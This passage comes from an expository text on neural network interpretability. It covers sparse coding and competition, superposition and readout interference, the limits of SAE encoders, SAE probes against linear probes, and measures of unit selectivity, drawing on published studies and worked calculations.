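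In a second test, Paiton and colleagues compared LCA units with linear units that had the same weights. From 100,000 natural image patches, they selected those that evoked at least half of each unit's maximum response. Fewer patches met this threshold for the LCA units, and those that did were at a smaller angle to the weight vector. Adding units to the network made the LCA units slightly more selective but had little effect on the linear ones.

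The filters were the same, so they can't explain the result, but competition may not be the only cause. LCA units also have a threshold, which by itself raises the drive needed to reach half the maximum response. If the largest drive is 4, a linear unit reaches half its maximum at a drive of 2. With a threshold of 0.8, the maximum is 3.2, and reaching half of it takes a drive of 2.4. Comparing LCA units with an LN unit that had the same weights and threshold would separate the two causes. The increase with the number of units suggests that competition contributes.

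The same geometry affects *adversarial attacks*, small changes to an input designed to mislead a network. A unit's response changes fastest along its gradient, which is at right angles to the iso-response surface. For an LN unit, moving along the gradient adds the filter to the input and leaves everything else in place. In the two-unit example at (1.2, 1), the gradient points along (1, −0.75), so moving along it adds unit 1's pattern and removes what competes with it. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that successful attacks on LCA networks would have to make the image look more like the target.

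They trained image classifiers with and without an LCA first layer, matched for size and accuracy, and changed each image until the classifier was 90% confident in a wrong label. In all but one comparison, the classifier with the LCA layer required a larger change on average. For handwritten digits, the altered image also tended to resemble the new label. The advantage was smaller for photographs and for deeper classifiers. All the attacks followed gradients, so the experiment doesn't rule out that another kind of attack could succeed with a smaller change.

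Competition may also help to explain why orientation tuning in cortex often keeps its width as contrast changes. For the two-unit network, we can compute the angle towards unit 2 at which unit 1's response falls to half its peak:

| Contrast | LN unit with threshold 0.1 | Unit 1 with competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41° | 26° |
| 1 | 57° | 29° |
| 5 | 59° | 29° |

The tuning of the linear-nonlinear (LN) unit widens as the drive increases because more of its tuning curve rises above threshold, which is known as the iceberg effect. With competition from a neighbouring unit, the tuning is narrower and its width is much more constant, because the neighbour's inhibition grows along with the drive.

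Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, found constant orientation tuning in a full LCA network trained on natural scenes. They repeated a range of physiological experiments on 72 simulated units, with the same parameters throughout. The network also reproduced *end-stopping*, in which a cell responds less when a bar grows longer than the cell's receptive field. A short bar best fits the cell's own pattern, but units with other receptive fields represent a long bar better and suppress the cell. This suppression is weaker at low contrast, so a unit's preferred stimulus size increases, as it does in real neurons. The increase averaged 16% in the model, less than physiologists typically report.

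The model reproduces an impressive range of effects, given that its only objective is a sparse, accurate code. But Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that an earlier model with a different objective reproduces nearly all of them, which weakens the evidence that the cortex performs sparse coding.

### Curved surfaces in deep networks

Competition within a layer isn't the only way to produce curvature. The smaller of two projections, which gave the hyperselective unit in the first table, can be written as

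min(v·x, g·x) = v·x − max(0, v·x − g·x)

Two layers of LN units can compute this exactly. Each unit's equal-response surfaces are flat with respect to the layer that feeds it, but the last unit's are curved with respect to x. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) finds that a flat boundary at the last layer, when mapped back to the input, can have curvature that grows exponentially with depth. Paiton and colleagues accept that a deep network could imitate an LCA layer but note that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. A late unit's surfaces could bend either way, so they have to be measured.

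The shape of an equal-response surface also depends on the space in which a researcher draws it. A language model neuron behind RMSNorm has flat surfaces in the space of rescaled vectors. In the raw residual stream, its response depends on the cosine between the input and w, so its surfaces are cones around w that open away from the origin. An SAE latent that applies max(0, ·) to its own score has flat surfaces in activation space, but a TopK latent drops to zero when enough other latents score higher.

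*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) describes a theorem about layered networks in which no layer has more units than the one before, every response curve rises, and the weight matrices are not degenerate. A unit's response in such a network can't peak inside the range of possible inputs. Its surfaces of equal response can bend, but they can't close into a shell, because a closed shell would have to enclose a highest or lowest point. Many modern networks contain layers that are wider than the one before, so their units can have isolated peaks.

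*Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015) reports searches for the inputs that most strongly activate units at different depths of trained image networks. For deep units, the response along many search paths fell before rising to the optimum. The response also dropped more sharply around the optimum than it did for shallow units.

In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) made a more detailed map of ResNet50-robust, an image network trained to resist adversarial attacks. They used a second network to generate images from lists of 4,096 numbers, and searched for images that produced a chosen response in a unit. Some searches started at one of the unit's peaks and others at random points. They ran 792,000 searches in total, covering 60 units in each of six layers.

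Wang and Ponce first compared distances around a single peak. For each response level, they divided the largest image change that gave that response by the smallest. A ratio of 1 would mean the response falls equally fast in every direction. The ratio averaged 1.77 in the second-to-last layer and was much larger in the middle layers. Near a peak, a late unit therefore responds roughly according to an image's distance from one preferred image, rather than its projection onto a direction.

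The second measurement compared searches from a peak with searches from random points, which always led to images further from the original peak. In the middle layers, these images were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far away, and the ratio was larger for late units. Wang and Ponce conclude that a unit has several separate peaks, joined by ridges in the middle layers and more isolated in the late ones. This conclusion assumes that a search from one peak can reach everything connected to it. If a search got stuck, the peaks would seem more separate than they are. Distance was also measured in a way designed to match human judgements of similarity, so the peaks might look less round if it were measured in pixels.

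The same paper maps the responses of recorded neurons on curved sections through the space of generated images. For one neuron in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, the contour around the peak where the response was 80% of its maximum ran through images of a round object in every hue, so the response hardly depended on colour. Many other contours could not be described so simply in words.

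Such circular contours are consistent with an LN unit. Wang and Ponce kept the length of the 4,096-number list constant, which confines it to a sphere. Points on a sphere at the same angle from a direction have the same projection onto it, so even a plain projection has circular contours there. Several peaks on one map are harder to explain with a single direction and a rising curve. A map around one strong input would miss the other peaks, so for a late unit it is safer to start the search from several unrelated inputs that all drive it strongly.

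## Reading one feature among many that overlap

A plain projection onto one feature's direction also picks up a share of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. A sparse coding network corrects for this by reducing a unit's response to any part of the input that another unit accounts for better. Many researchers think language models store far more features than a layer has dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and a plain projection will mix features together.

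### More features than dimensions

Suppose that feature j has a direction a_j and, for each input, a value z_j, which is zero when the feature is absent. If features combine linearly, the layer's activations are

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, checked this kind of addition in an image network. Adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave a result close to the activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples showed the effect in the activations but not in the pixels. The test is small and doesn't show how many features the network stores.

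In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. This can still work because each input involves few features (a sentence about cricket doesn't need features for organic chemistry) and because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d.

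Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the activations x are a weighted sum of directions. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature has a filter b whose dot product with x gives the feature's value, up to a small error. Both hold for the two-channel recording of a signal and a heartbeat, because the filter (1, −1) is at right angles to the heartbeat's direction, (1, 1). With three features in two dimensions, a filter for one feature would have to be at right angles to both of the others, which is impossible unless those two lie along the same line.

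### Interference

A readout with direction b returns

b·x = z_i (b·a_i) + Σ z_j (b·a_j)

where the sum covers every feature except i. If b·a_i = 1, the readout gives the feature's own value plus the value of each other active feature multiplied by its overlap with b. Garg and colleagues call the extra part *interference*.

Consider a layer with 4,096 dimensions that stores a million features in random directions of length 1. On each input, 100 of them are active with a value of 1, and the readout for each feature uses that feature's own direction. The overlap between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. Adding up 100 such overlaps gives interference with a standard deviation of

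√100 / 64 = 0.16

An active feature therefore gives a reading of about 1 and an absent one about 0, each with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so an absent feature exceeds it with a probability of only 0.00069. But 999,900 features are absent, so about 690 of them pass the threshold alongside the 100 that are active, and roughly seven out of eight detections are wrong.

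Raising the threshold to 0.74 leaves about one false alarm and misses only about five of the 100 active features. This works because all the active features have the same value. If their values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interference would be smaller, and a threshold of 0.43 would leave about one false alarm but miss about 43 active features.

One strong feature can distort the reading as much as all of this background. If an unrelated feature has a value of 10 and an overlap of 0.1 with b, it adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, the same amount the wanted feature would add at a value of 1. Again, a strong input and a well-matched one can't be told apart from the reading, but here both are parts of a single activation vector. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely overlap by as much as 0.1, but the directions in a trained network need not be random.

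A better filter can remove interference that comes from a few known features. Let a₁ be the wanted direction and a₂ the strong one. The filter b = (a₁ − 0.1a₂)/0.99 returns 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. It is only 0.5% longer than a₁, so interference from everything else barely increases. This method can't remove interference from a million features at once, because the filter has only 4,096 numbers to adjust.

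A researcher who has an SAE for the layer can use it to look for the features responsible for a high score. Replacing x with its reconstruction splits the reading into a constant plus one term for each active latent. Each term is the latent's activity times the overlap of its decoder vector with b. If the largest terms for a high-scoring text come from latents unrelated to the concept, the score is probably interference. The reconstruction error also contributes to the reading, so the researcher should check that this contribution is small.

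### How many dimensions a readout needs

*Compressed sensing* is the theory of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. If at most k of m features are active and the readout may be nonlinear, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

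Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply both formulas to a million features with 100 active:

nonlinear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions

linear: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. Based on these figures, its activations would contain enough information to recover every feature, but no set of linear readouts could recover them all.

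Both formulas assume that the activations are an exact sum of features without noise, and the nonlinear one also assumes that the directions are known and suitably spread out. Both leave out a constant factor, which the calculation sets to 1. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the formula's value, which would mean 1,840 dimensions here, still well below the 4,096 available.

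The linear figure is less well supported. The proof covers only readouts whose permitted error exceeds √5 k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 in this example. The features' values lie between −1 and 1, so a readout that always returned zero would never be off by more than 1. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they mainly care about cases where k is comparable to log m. In this example, however, k is 100 and log m is about 14.

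The theorem also covers the worst possible combination of active features, and random combinations are much easier to read. With random directions and active features that all have a value of 1, about 9,000 dimensions are enough for a threshold of 0.5 to give only one false alarm per input. A guarantee for every combination can require far more dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound keeps every overlap below the permitted error divided by k. For an error of 0.5, this limit is 0.005. Random directions would need about two million dimensions to meet it, which is more than enough to give each feature its own dimension.

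So 20,000 is best taken as an illustration, but the difference in growth between the two formulas is better established. Doubling the number of active features to 200 raises the nonlinear formula's result from 920 to 1,700 and the linear one's from 20,000 to 64,000. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound also applies to using a threshold to classify features as present or absent, so adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't greatly increase how many features it can read.

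### What an SAE encoder cannot compute

An SAE encoder is exactly such a readout, a linear map followed by a threshold. A small example shows what it misses. Place three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose that values are never negative and at most two features are active. Every point in the plane then lies in one of the three wedges between neighbouring directions. The wedge reveals which two features may be active, and two equations give their values, so exact recovery is possible. Projecting onto each direction and setting negative results to zero does worse:

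| True values | Activations | Projections, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.2, 1, 0) | (−0.3, 0.87) | (0, 0.9, 0) |

In the last row, the encoder misses the first feature because the second one pushes its projection below zero. The locally competitive algorithm would recover the correct values, 0.2 and 1, if its threshold were negligible. The two directions have a negative overlap, so the second unit's activity excites the first.

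No other choice of weights solves the problem. A filter w for the first feature must satisfy w·a₁ = 1. It must also return 1 when features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, so w·a₂ must be 0. By the same argument, w·a₃ must be 0. But only the zero vector is at right angles to both a₂ and a₃, which contradicts w·a₁ = 1.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general version. Whenever features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active together, an encoder of this kind gets some sparse codes wrong, even where compressed sensing could recover them. The difference between the code that a fixed encoder computes in one pass and the best code that a separate search could find for each input is the *amortisation gap*. (An encoder is "amortised" because it does the hard work once, during training, and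 reuses the result for every later input.)

The proof shows that the gap isn't zero, but not how large it is. Its standard for success is perfect recovery of every possible code, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a simple encoder can succeed on most codes from a particular distribution. The proof also doesn't cover encoders that have several layers or repeatedly refine their estimate.

### Wrong encoder or wrong directions

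To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They matched each true feature with one latent and averaged the correlations between the paired values, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. They compared an SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, per-input sparse coding, and a hybrid that kept the SAE's decoder vectors but searched for the best code for each input.

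When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, the one with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. When they supplied the true directions instead, it scored nearly 10% higher, and the hybrid scored highest. Those results support the view that the encoder is the problem. But when the methods also had to learn the directions, the SAE, the hybrid and the encoder with a hidden layer all scored similarly. Only sparse coding, which learned its own directions, did clearly better, by more than 10%. A better search therefore helped little with directions that the SAE had learned.

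Barin-Pacela and colleagues reach that conclusion directly. They generated features with values between 0 and 1 and tested whether each method could detect when feature 1 exceeded 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the list, and in the test data only with features from the other half. A method that relied on the features that accompanied feature 1 in training would therefore fail on the test data.

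With the true directions, per-input sparse coding classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Another test kept the decoder vectors of trained SAEs and replaced only the encoder with a search for each input. The correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own directions reached 0.75 to 0.95. The SAEs' decoder vectors had about the right length but often pointed in the wrong direction.

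TopK SAEs were an exception when the problem was small. With 100 features, their decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but that advantage disappeared with 5,000 features. At that size, a TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, about ten, but only 3% of them were correct.

These experiments make a good case that the directions matter more than the encoder, though the encoder also contributes to the failure. Replacing it consistently helped in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' fuller results, especially on new combinations. The larger problems also had little training data. The comparisons across sizes used 5,000 training examples, so with 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature would occur in only about ten examples. Sparse coding also failed to find the directions at that size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested up to 100,000 examples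 and found that the SAEs barely improved or got worse, but only with 100 features. SAEs for language models usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens, so it remains unclear whether their directions are as poor.

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well logistic probes classified text using each method's output. They used eight datasets and two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

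| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE code | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Per-input sparse coding with its own directions | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on each model, which hardly justifies a 200-step search for every input. The methods for Pythia also learned from only 50,000 tokens. Most importantly, the test texts weren't designed to include new combinations of concepts, so the experiment can't confirm the failure found in the artificial data.

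O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe 500 GPT-2 Small latents from each method, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. The researchers suspect that poor tuning held sparse coding back. These scores show that a more complex encoder can still produce latents that are easy to describe, though a latent can be easy to describe without matching a feature the model uses.

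Interference matters when choosing an encoder because neurons in the next layer face it too. Like an SAE latent, each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. An encoder that searches over many steps may recover a feature that no single neuron in that layer can read, so finding the feature doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Why simple probes do so well

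The clearest evidence for ordinary probes comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compares SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, the SAE probe was trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, to the raw activations.

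Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE probes added. Choosing by test results would have favored whichever group had more methods. On Gemma-2-9B, with plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

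They expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, since a few meaningful latents might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations. They tried as few as two training examples and classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and found no average improvement in either case. With up to half the labels flipped at random, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, logistic regression generally did better.

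In one of those tasks, a probe learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was then tested on sentences in another language. The eight latents that best separated the classes included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe slightly. Some of the latents selected for their correlation with the label evidently had little to do with the concept.

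Both kinds of probe used labels, so the comparison measures what an SAE adds once labels are available. An SAE computes its code from the activations, so the code can't contain information about the label that the activations lack. It usually contains less, because the reconstruction is imperfect and the probe uses only some of the latents. The code could help only by arranging the same information more conveniently, and in these tests that wasn't enough to give the SAE probes an advantage.

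Labels also make the interference problem much easier. An SAE has to find directions for all features at once, without labels to indicate which distinctions matter. A probe needs only one filter for one concept, so training can adjust its few thousand weights to cancel the other features that cause mistakes on the labelled examples, as the filter (a₁ − 0.1a₂)/0.99 cancelled a single strong feature.

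Despite this success, linear readouts can recover the features poorly overall. In their largest simulation, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a linear readout on the true values of all 10,000 features. Its average correlation with those values was only 0.07. Yet for the one feature behind the test label, the readout ranked a positive example above a negative one about 93% of the time. Testing only that label would not have revealed how poorly the readout recovered the other features.

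People usually train SAEs because they can suggest concepts that nobody has thought to label, which probes can't do. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at related uses, such as finding mislabelled examples and accidental correlations in a dataset. The SAEs seemed helpful at first, but improved versions of simpler methods achieved similar results. Whether SAEs are useful for exploring a model without a particular dataset in mind is still an open question.

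### Concepts split across latents

Even an SAE that reconstructs activations well may divide one concept among several latents. If three latents cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the cases of a concept, the best of them misses half the cases, even if it never activates when the concept is absent. The fact that it is inactive is then poor evidence that the concept is absent, however convincing its top examples look.

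*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image networks, which divide a picture into small patches and compute an activation vector for each. An SAE may use different latents for neighbouring patches of the same lawn, leaving gaps in the region that the "grass" latent should cover. Mencattini and colleagues trace these gaps partly to the training loss, which sums a separate error term for each patch. Shuffling the patches leaves the total unchanged, so the loss does not favour one latent that covers a region over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

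Activations aren't independent across patches. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of patches from elsewhere in the image. Mencattini and colleagues therefore built *Spatial-SAE*, which divides each patch's code into two parts. One part comes from the neighbouring patches, and the loss penalises differences between neighbours. The other describes what remains, such as edges and small objects.

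They tested Spatial-SAE with four common kinds of SAE on artificial images with known concepts, using 300 settings for each kind. It recovered the concepts better in every setting for two kinds, in 98.7% of settings for a third and in 85.7% for the fourth. The images had smooth regions by design, which favours the method, although the way they were generated didn't follow its assumptions exactly.

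On real photographs, Mencattini and colleagues found the best single latent for each labelled class and compared its detection score with that of a linear probe. With TopK, the best latent reached 57.5% of the probe's score in an ordinary SAE and 65.4% in Spatial-SAE. But Spatial-SAE reconstructed activations less well. It explained 0.11 less of the variance for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 less for the finest detail. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong goal, since pieces of a concept can reconstruct activations better than the whole. That is a fair point, but a gap of 0.37 is large for anyone who needs the detail.

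Spatial-SAE also changes what an active latent means. The smooth part of the code depends only on a patch's neighbours, so a "grass" latent can be active on a patch because grass surrounds it. That may be ideal for outlining a lawn, but the latent's activity is no longer a readout of that patch's own activations.

A principled test for when a division is wrong may exist. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sets of directions by their size and by how many features they need to describe an input. If the data contain every combination of the true features, any other set that is efficient by these two measures must use at least twice as many features as the true set for some input. Real texts and photographs don't contain every combination, however. Training an SAE of fixed width also doesn't reward leaving latents unused, so it can divide a concept simply because spare latents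 are available.

Some divisions arise because a latent can't be negative. An SAE then needs two latents for a scale such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", even if both ends lie along the same line. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, let latents take either sign. In two language models, their SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one with twice as many latents, and sometimes more. Depending on the model and the part studied, between 4% and 77% of the signed latents were active often enough on both sides to measure. But when they examined the texts without knowing which method had produced them, they could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a latent.

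## Testing selectivity with counter-examples and controls

All of a unit's top examples can show the same concept even though the unit misses most other cases of it, or responds moderately to thousands of inputs that lack it. Testing selectivity therefore requires counting both kinds of error. The usual measures of selectivity weight these errors very differently, so the same unit can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

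### One unit, several scores

Suppose a researcher tests a unit on 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. Its mean response is 10 to images of buses and 1 to all other images. The *class selectivity index* compares μ_max, the mean response to the class that drives the unit most, with μ_rest, the mean response to the other classes:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest) = (10 − 1) / (10 + 1) = 0.82

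An index of 0 means the average response is the same for every class, and 1 means the unit is active for only one class.

To use the unit as a detector, the researcher also needs a threshold. The *hit rate* h is the share of bus images that produce a response above the threshold, and the *false-alarm rate* f is the share of other images that do. Suppose these are 60% and 0.5%. The unit then flags 30 of the 50 bus images and about 250 of the 49,950 other images. The *precision*, the share of flagged images that show buses, is 30 out of about 280, or about 11%.

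Precision depends on the base rate π, the share of all images that show a bus:

precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

With the same hit and false-alarm rates, precision is 11% when one image in 1,000 shows a bus, 55% when one in 100 does, and 99% when half do, so a balanced test set would make this unit look almost perfect.

The remaining measures depend on how the responses vary around their means. We assume that the responses in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 3.18, so that a threshold of 9.2 gives the rates above.

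| Measure | Value for this unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | How responses vary around the means |
| Precision among the 5 strongest responses | About 85% | Nearly all of the unit's activity |
| Precision among the 60 strongest responses | About 31% | The buses that the unit misses |
| Area under the curve | 0.98 | How rare buses are |
| Hit rate | 60% | Responses to other images |
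| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | How many other images there are |
| Precision at the threshold | 11% | The buses that the unit misses |

The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the area under a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image of a bus evokes a larger response than a randomly chosen image without one. Because it compares one image of each kind, it doesn't depend on how rare buses are. No threshold makes this unit a good detector, even though its AUC is 0.98. Raising the threshold to 12 makes about half the detections correct, but the unit then finds only 13 of the 50 buses.

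The index uses only mean responses, so it can't distinguish a unit that gives 10 to every bus from one that gives 500 to a single bus and 0 to the other 49, if their mean responses to other images are equal. Adding 10 to every response lowers the index from 0.82 to 0.29, although the unit separates the images exactly as well as before. If the mean response to other images is negative, as it can be for a gated neuron, the index can exceed 1.

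### Units in AlexNet

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the index from similar ones in neuroscience. They pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. (They also report an "AUC", but theirs is the area under a plot of accuracy against the number of units removed.)

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying images. They recorded 5,210 units in three hidden layers, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they studied had a selectivity index above 0.9.

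Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most belonged to one class. One AlexNet unit met this criterion, with 59 monarch butterflies among its top 60 images and a selectivity index of 0.92. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold just below the top 60 would detect only 5% of them. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the monarchs. Even for the best of all the units, only 8% of the images in a class produced higher activation than every image from other classes. Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the detections to be wrong.

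They also set each unit's threshold to maximise *informedness*, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The best unit scored 0.91, and they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. From their numbers, that share could be at most about 98%. With a score of 0.91, the false-alarm rate is highest when the hit rate is 100%, and it would then be 9%, or about 65,000 images alongside the 1,241 monarchs.

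Much of this failure comes from choosing the threshold by informedness, which ignores the base rate. For the bus unit, the same rule gives a threshold of 5.5, at which nearly 99% of detections are wrong. About half are right at a threshold of 12. The low hit rates at high precision are better evidence that AlexNet has no monarch detector.

Gale and colleagues also showed people sets of images an algorithm had generated to excite a unit. In the two hidden layers tested, at least 80% of viewers saw a common object for fewer than 5% of units, compared with 59% of units in the output layer. For one hidden unit, viewers saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its mean response was highest for the class "monitor".

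These tests compare units only with the dataset's class labels. A unit could accurately detect some pattern that is more common on monarchs than elsewhere, and Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit does something like this. Their results therefore refute the label "monarch detector" but don't rule out an accurate one.

### Selective neurons in larger models

Later work found at least one neuron that passes a much harder test. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They looked for *Rosetta Neurons*, pairs of neurons in two independently trained models that are each other's closest match, judged by the correlation between their responses to the same inputs. The number of Rosetta Neurons grew with model size, but more slowly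 than the total number of neurons. With a growth exponent of 0.6, in the middle of the range they report, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons.

A case study used a Rosetta Neuron from the language model Pythia-6.9B, chosen because its top examples in a general text collection were JavaScript. The study used this neuron to rank functions from a different collection, which contained code in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6% of this collection, and the study selected that amount of code from the top of the ranking.

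The selection had an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines precision and hit rate, which were nearly equal here, so about 98% of the selected code was JavaScript and only about 0.1% of the code in other languages was selected. A second neuron from the same layer, which was not a Rosetta Neuron, had also been labeled "JavaScript" based on its top examples, but its F1 score was 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection.

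The test used a realistic base rate and included five other programming languages as counter-examples. It was still easier than detecting JavaScript token by token, because Dravid and colleagues averaged the neuron's response over each function. They also knew how much JavaScript to select, which a researcher with unlabelled data would not know.

They also claim more broadly that Rosetta Neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons become less selective. For image models, they tested this by giving GPT-5.4, an AI model that can read images, the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asking whether a single visual feature explained them all.

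To check the judge, Dravid and colleagues had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was 79% accurate and found 70% of the activating images. But the five activating images came from just below the top 20, and the other five came from the bottom half of the ranking, so the judge could score well without being able to predict moderate responses.

The judge also rated a smaller share of neurons as selective when it saw more images per neuron, but the gap between Rosetta Neurons and the rest remained. The comparison between the groups is therefore more reliable than either percentage. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether each neuron's output weights favoured a small set of tokens. This describes what the neuron adds to the model's predictions, which may differ from what activates it.

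They acknowledge that both measures are proxies, and that the answer depends on how finely one divides concepts. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs responds to one feature if "mammal" counts as a feature, but to two if "cat" and "dog" count separately.

### Whether a latent responds to new examples

People usually label an SAE latent from texts that already activate it. Such texts can't reveal the cases it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for those cases in four steps:

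1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, of which ten are its strongest examples and five are a sample weighted by activation.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Compute the latent's *sensitivity*, the share of new texts that activate it.

This is sensitivity in the medical sense, or hit rate. Tian and colleagues left out descriptions of the latents because a latent might fail to respond only because its description was bad. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

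The test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, including most of the 1,347 with a high interpretability score, which measures how well a description predicts a latent's activity. But 82 of those 1,347 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of the 82 responded to at most a fifth.

The 82 latents are about 6% of the interpretable ones, and some of them probably scored low by chance. With only ten texts, a latent whose true sensitivity is 0.7 has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. It has only a 0.2% chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so the evidence of insensitivity is stronger for the 23 latents that scored that low.

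A low score could also mean that the new texts were poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's known examples, without telling them where the texts came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate them. Poor imitations therefore explain few of the failures.

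Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Wider SAEs were also less sensitive in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested. One possible cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent such as "mathematics" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. The training penalty on active latents encourages this, and a wider SAE can include more specific latents.

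These averages exclude latents that were active too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped activating when Tian and colleagues shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled from the million-latent SAEs. The remaining latents are probably simpler and more common than the excluded ones, so the averages may be too favourable. The test also counts a weak response the same as a strong one.

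### Whether the texts that activate a latent fit its label

A latent can have perfect sensitivity and still be active on many texts that don't fit its label. To find out how often this happens, a researcher has to sample its whole range of activity. Suppose that a latent labelled "French text" is active on 1,000 tokens, and a researcher reads a sample from each of three bands:

| Activation | Tokens | Share that fit the label | Tokens that fit |
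|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, average 6 | 50 | 98% | 49 |
| Medium, average 2 | 150 | 70% | 105 |
| Weak, average 0.5 | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 31% | 314 |

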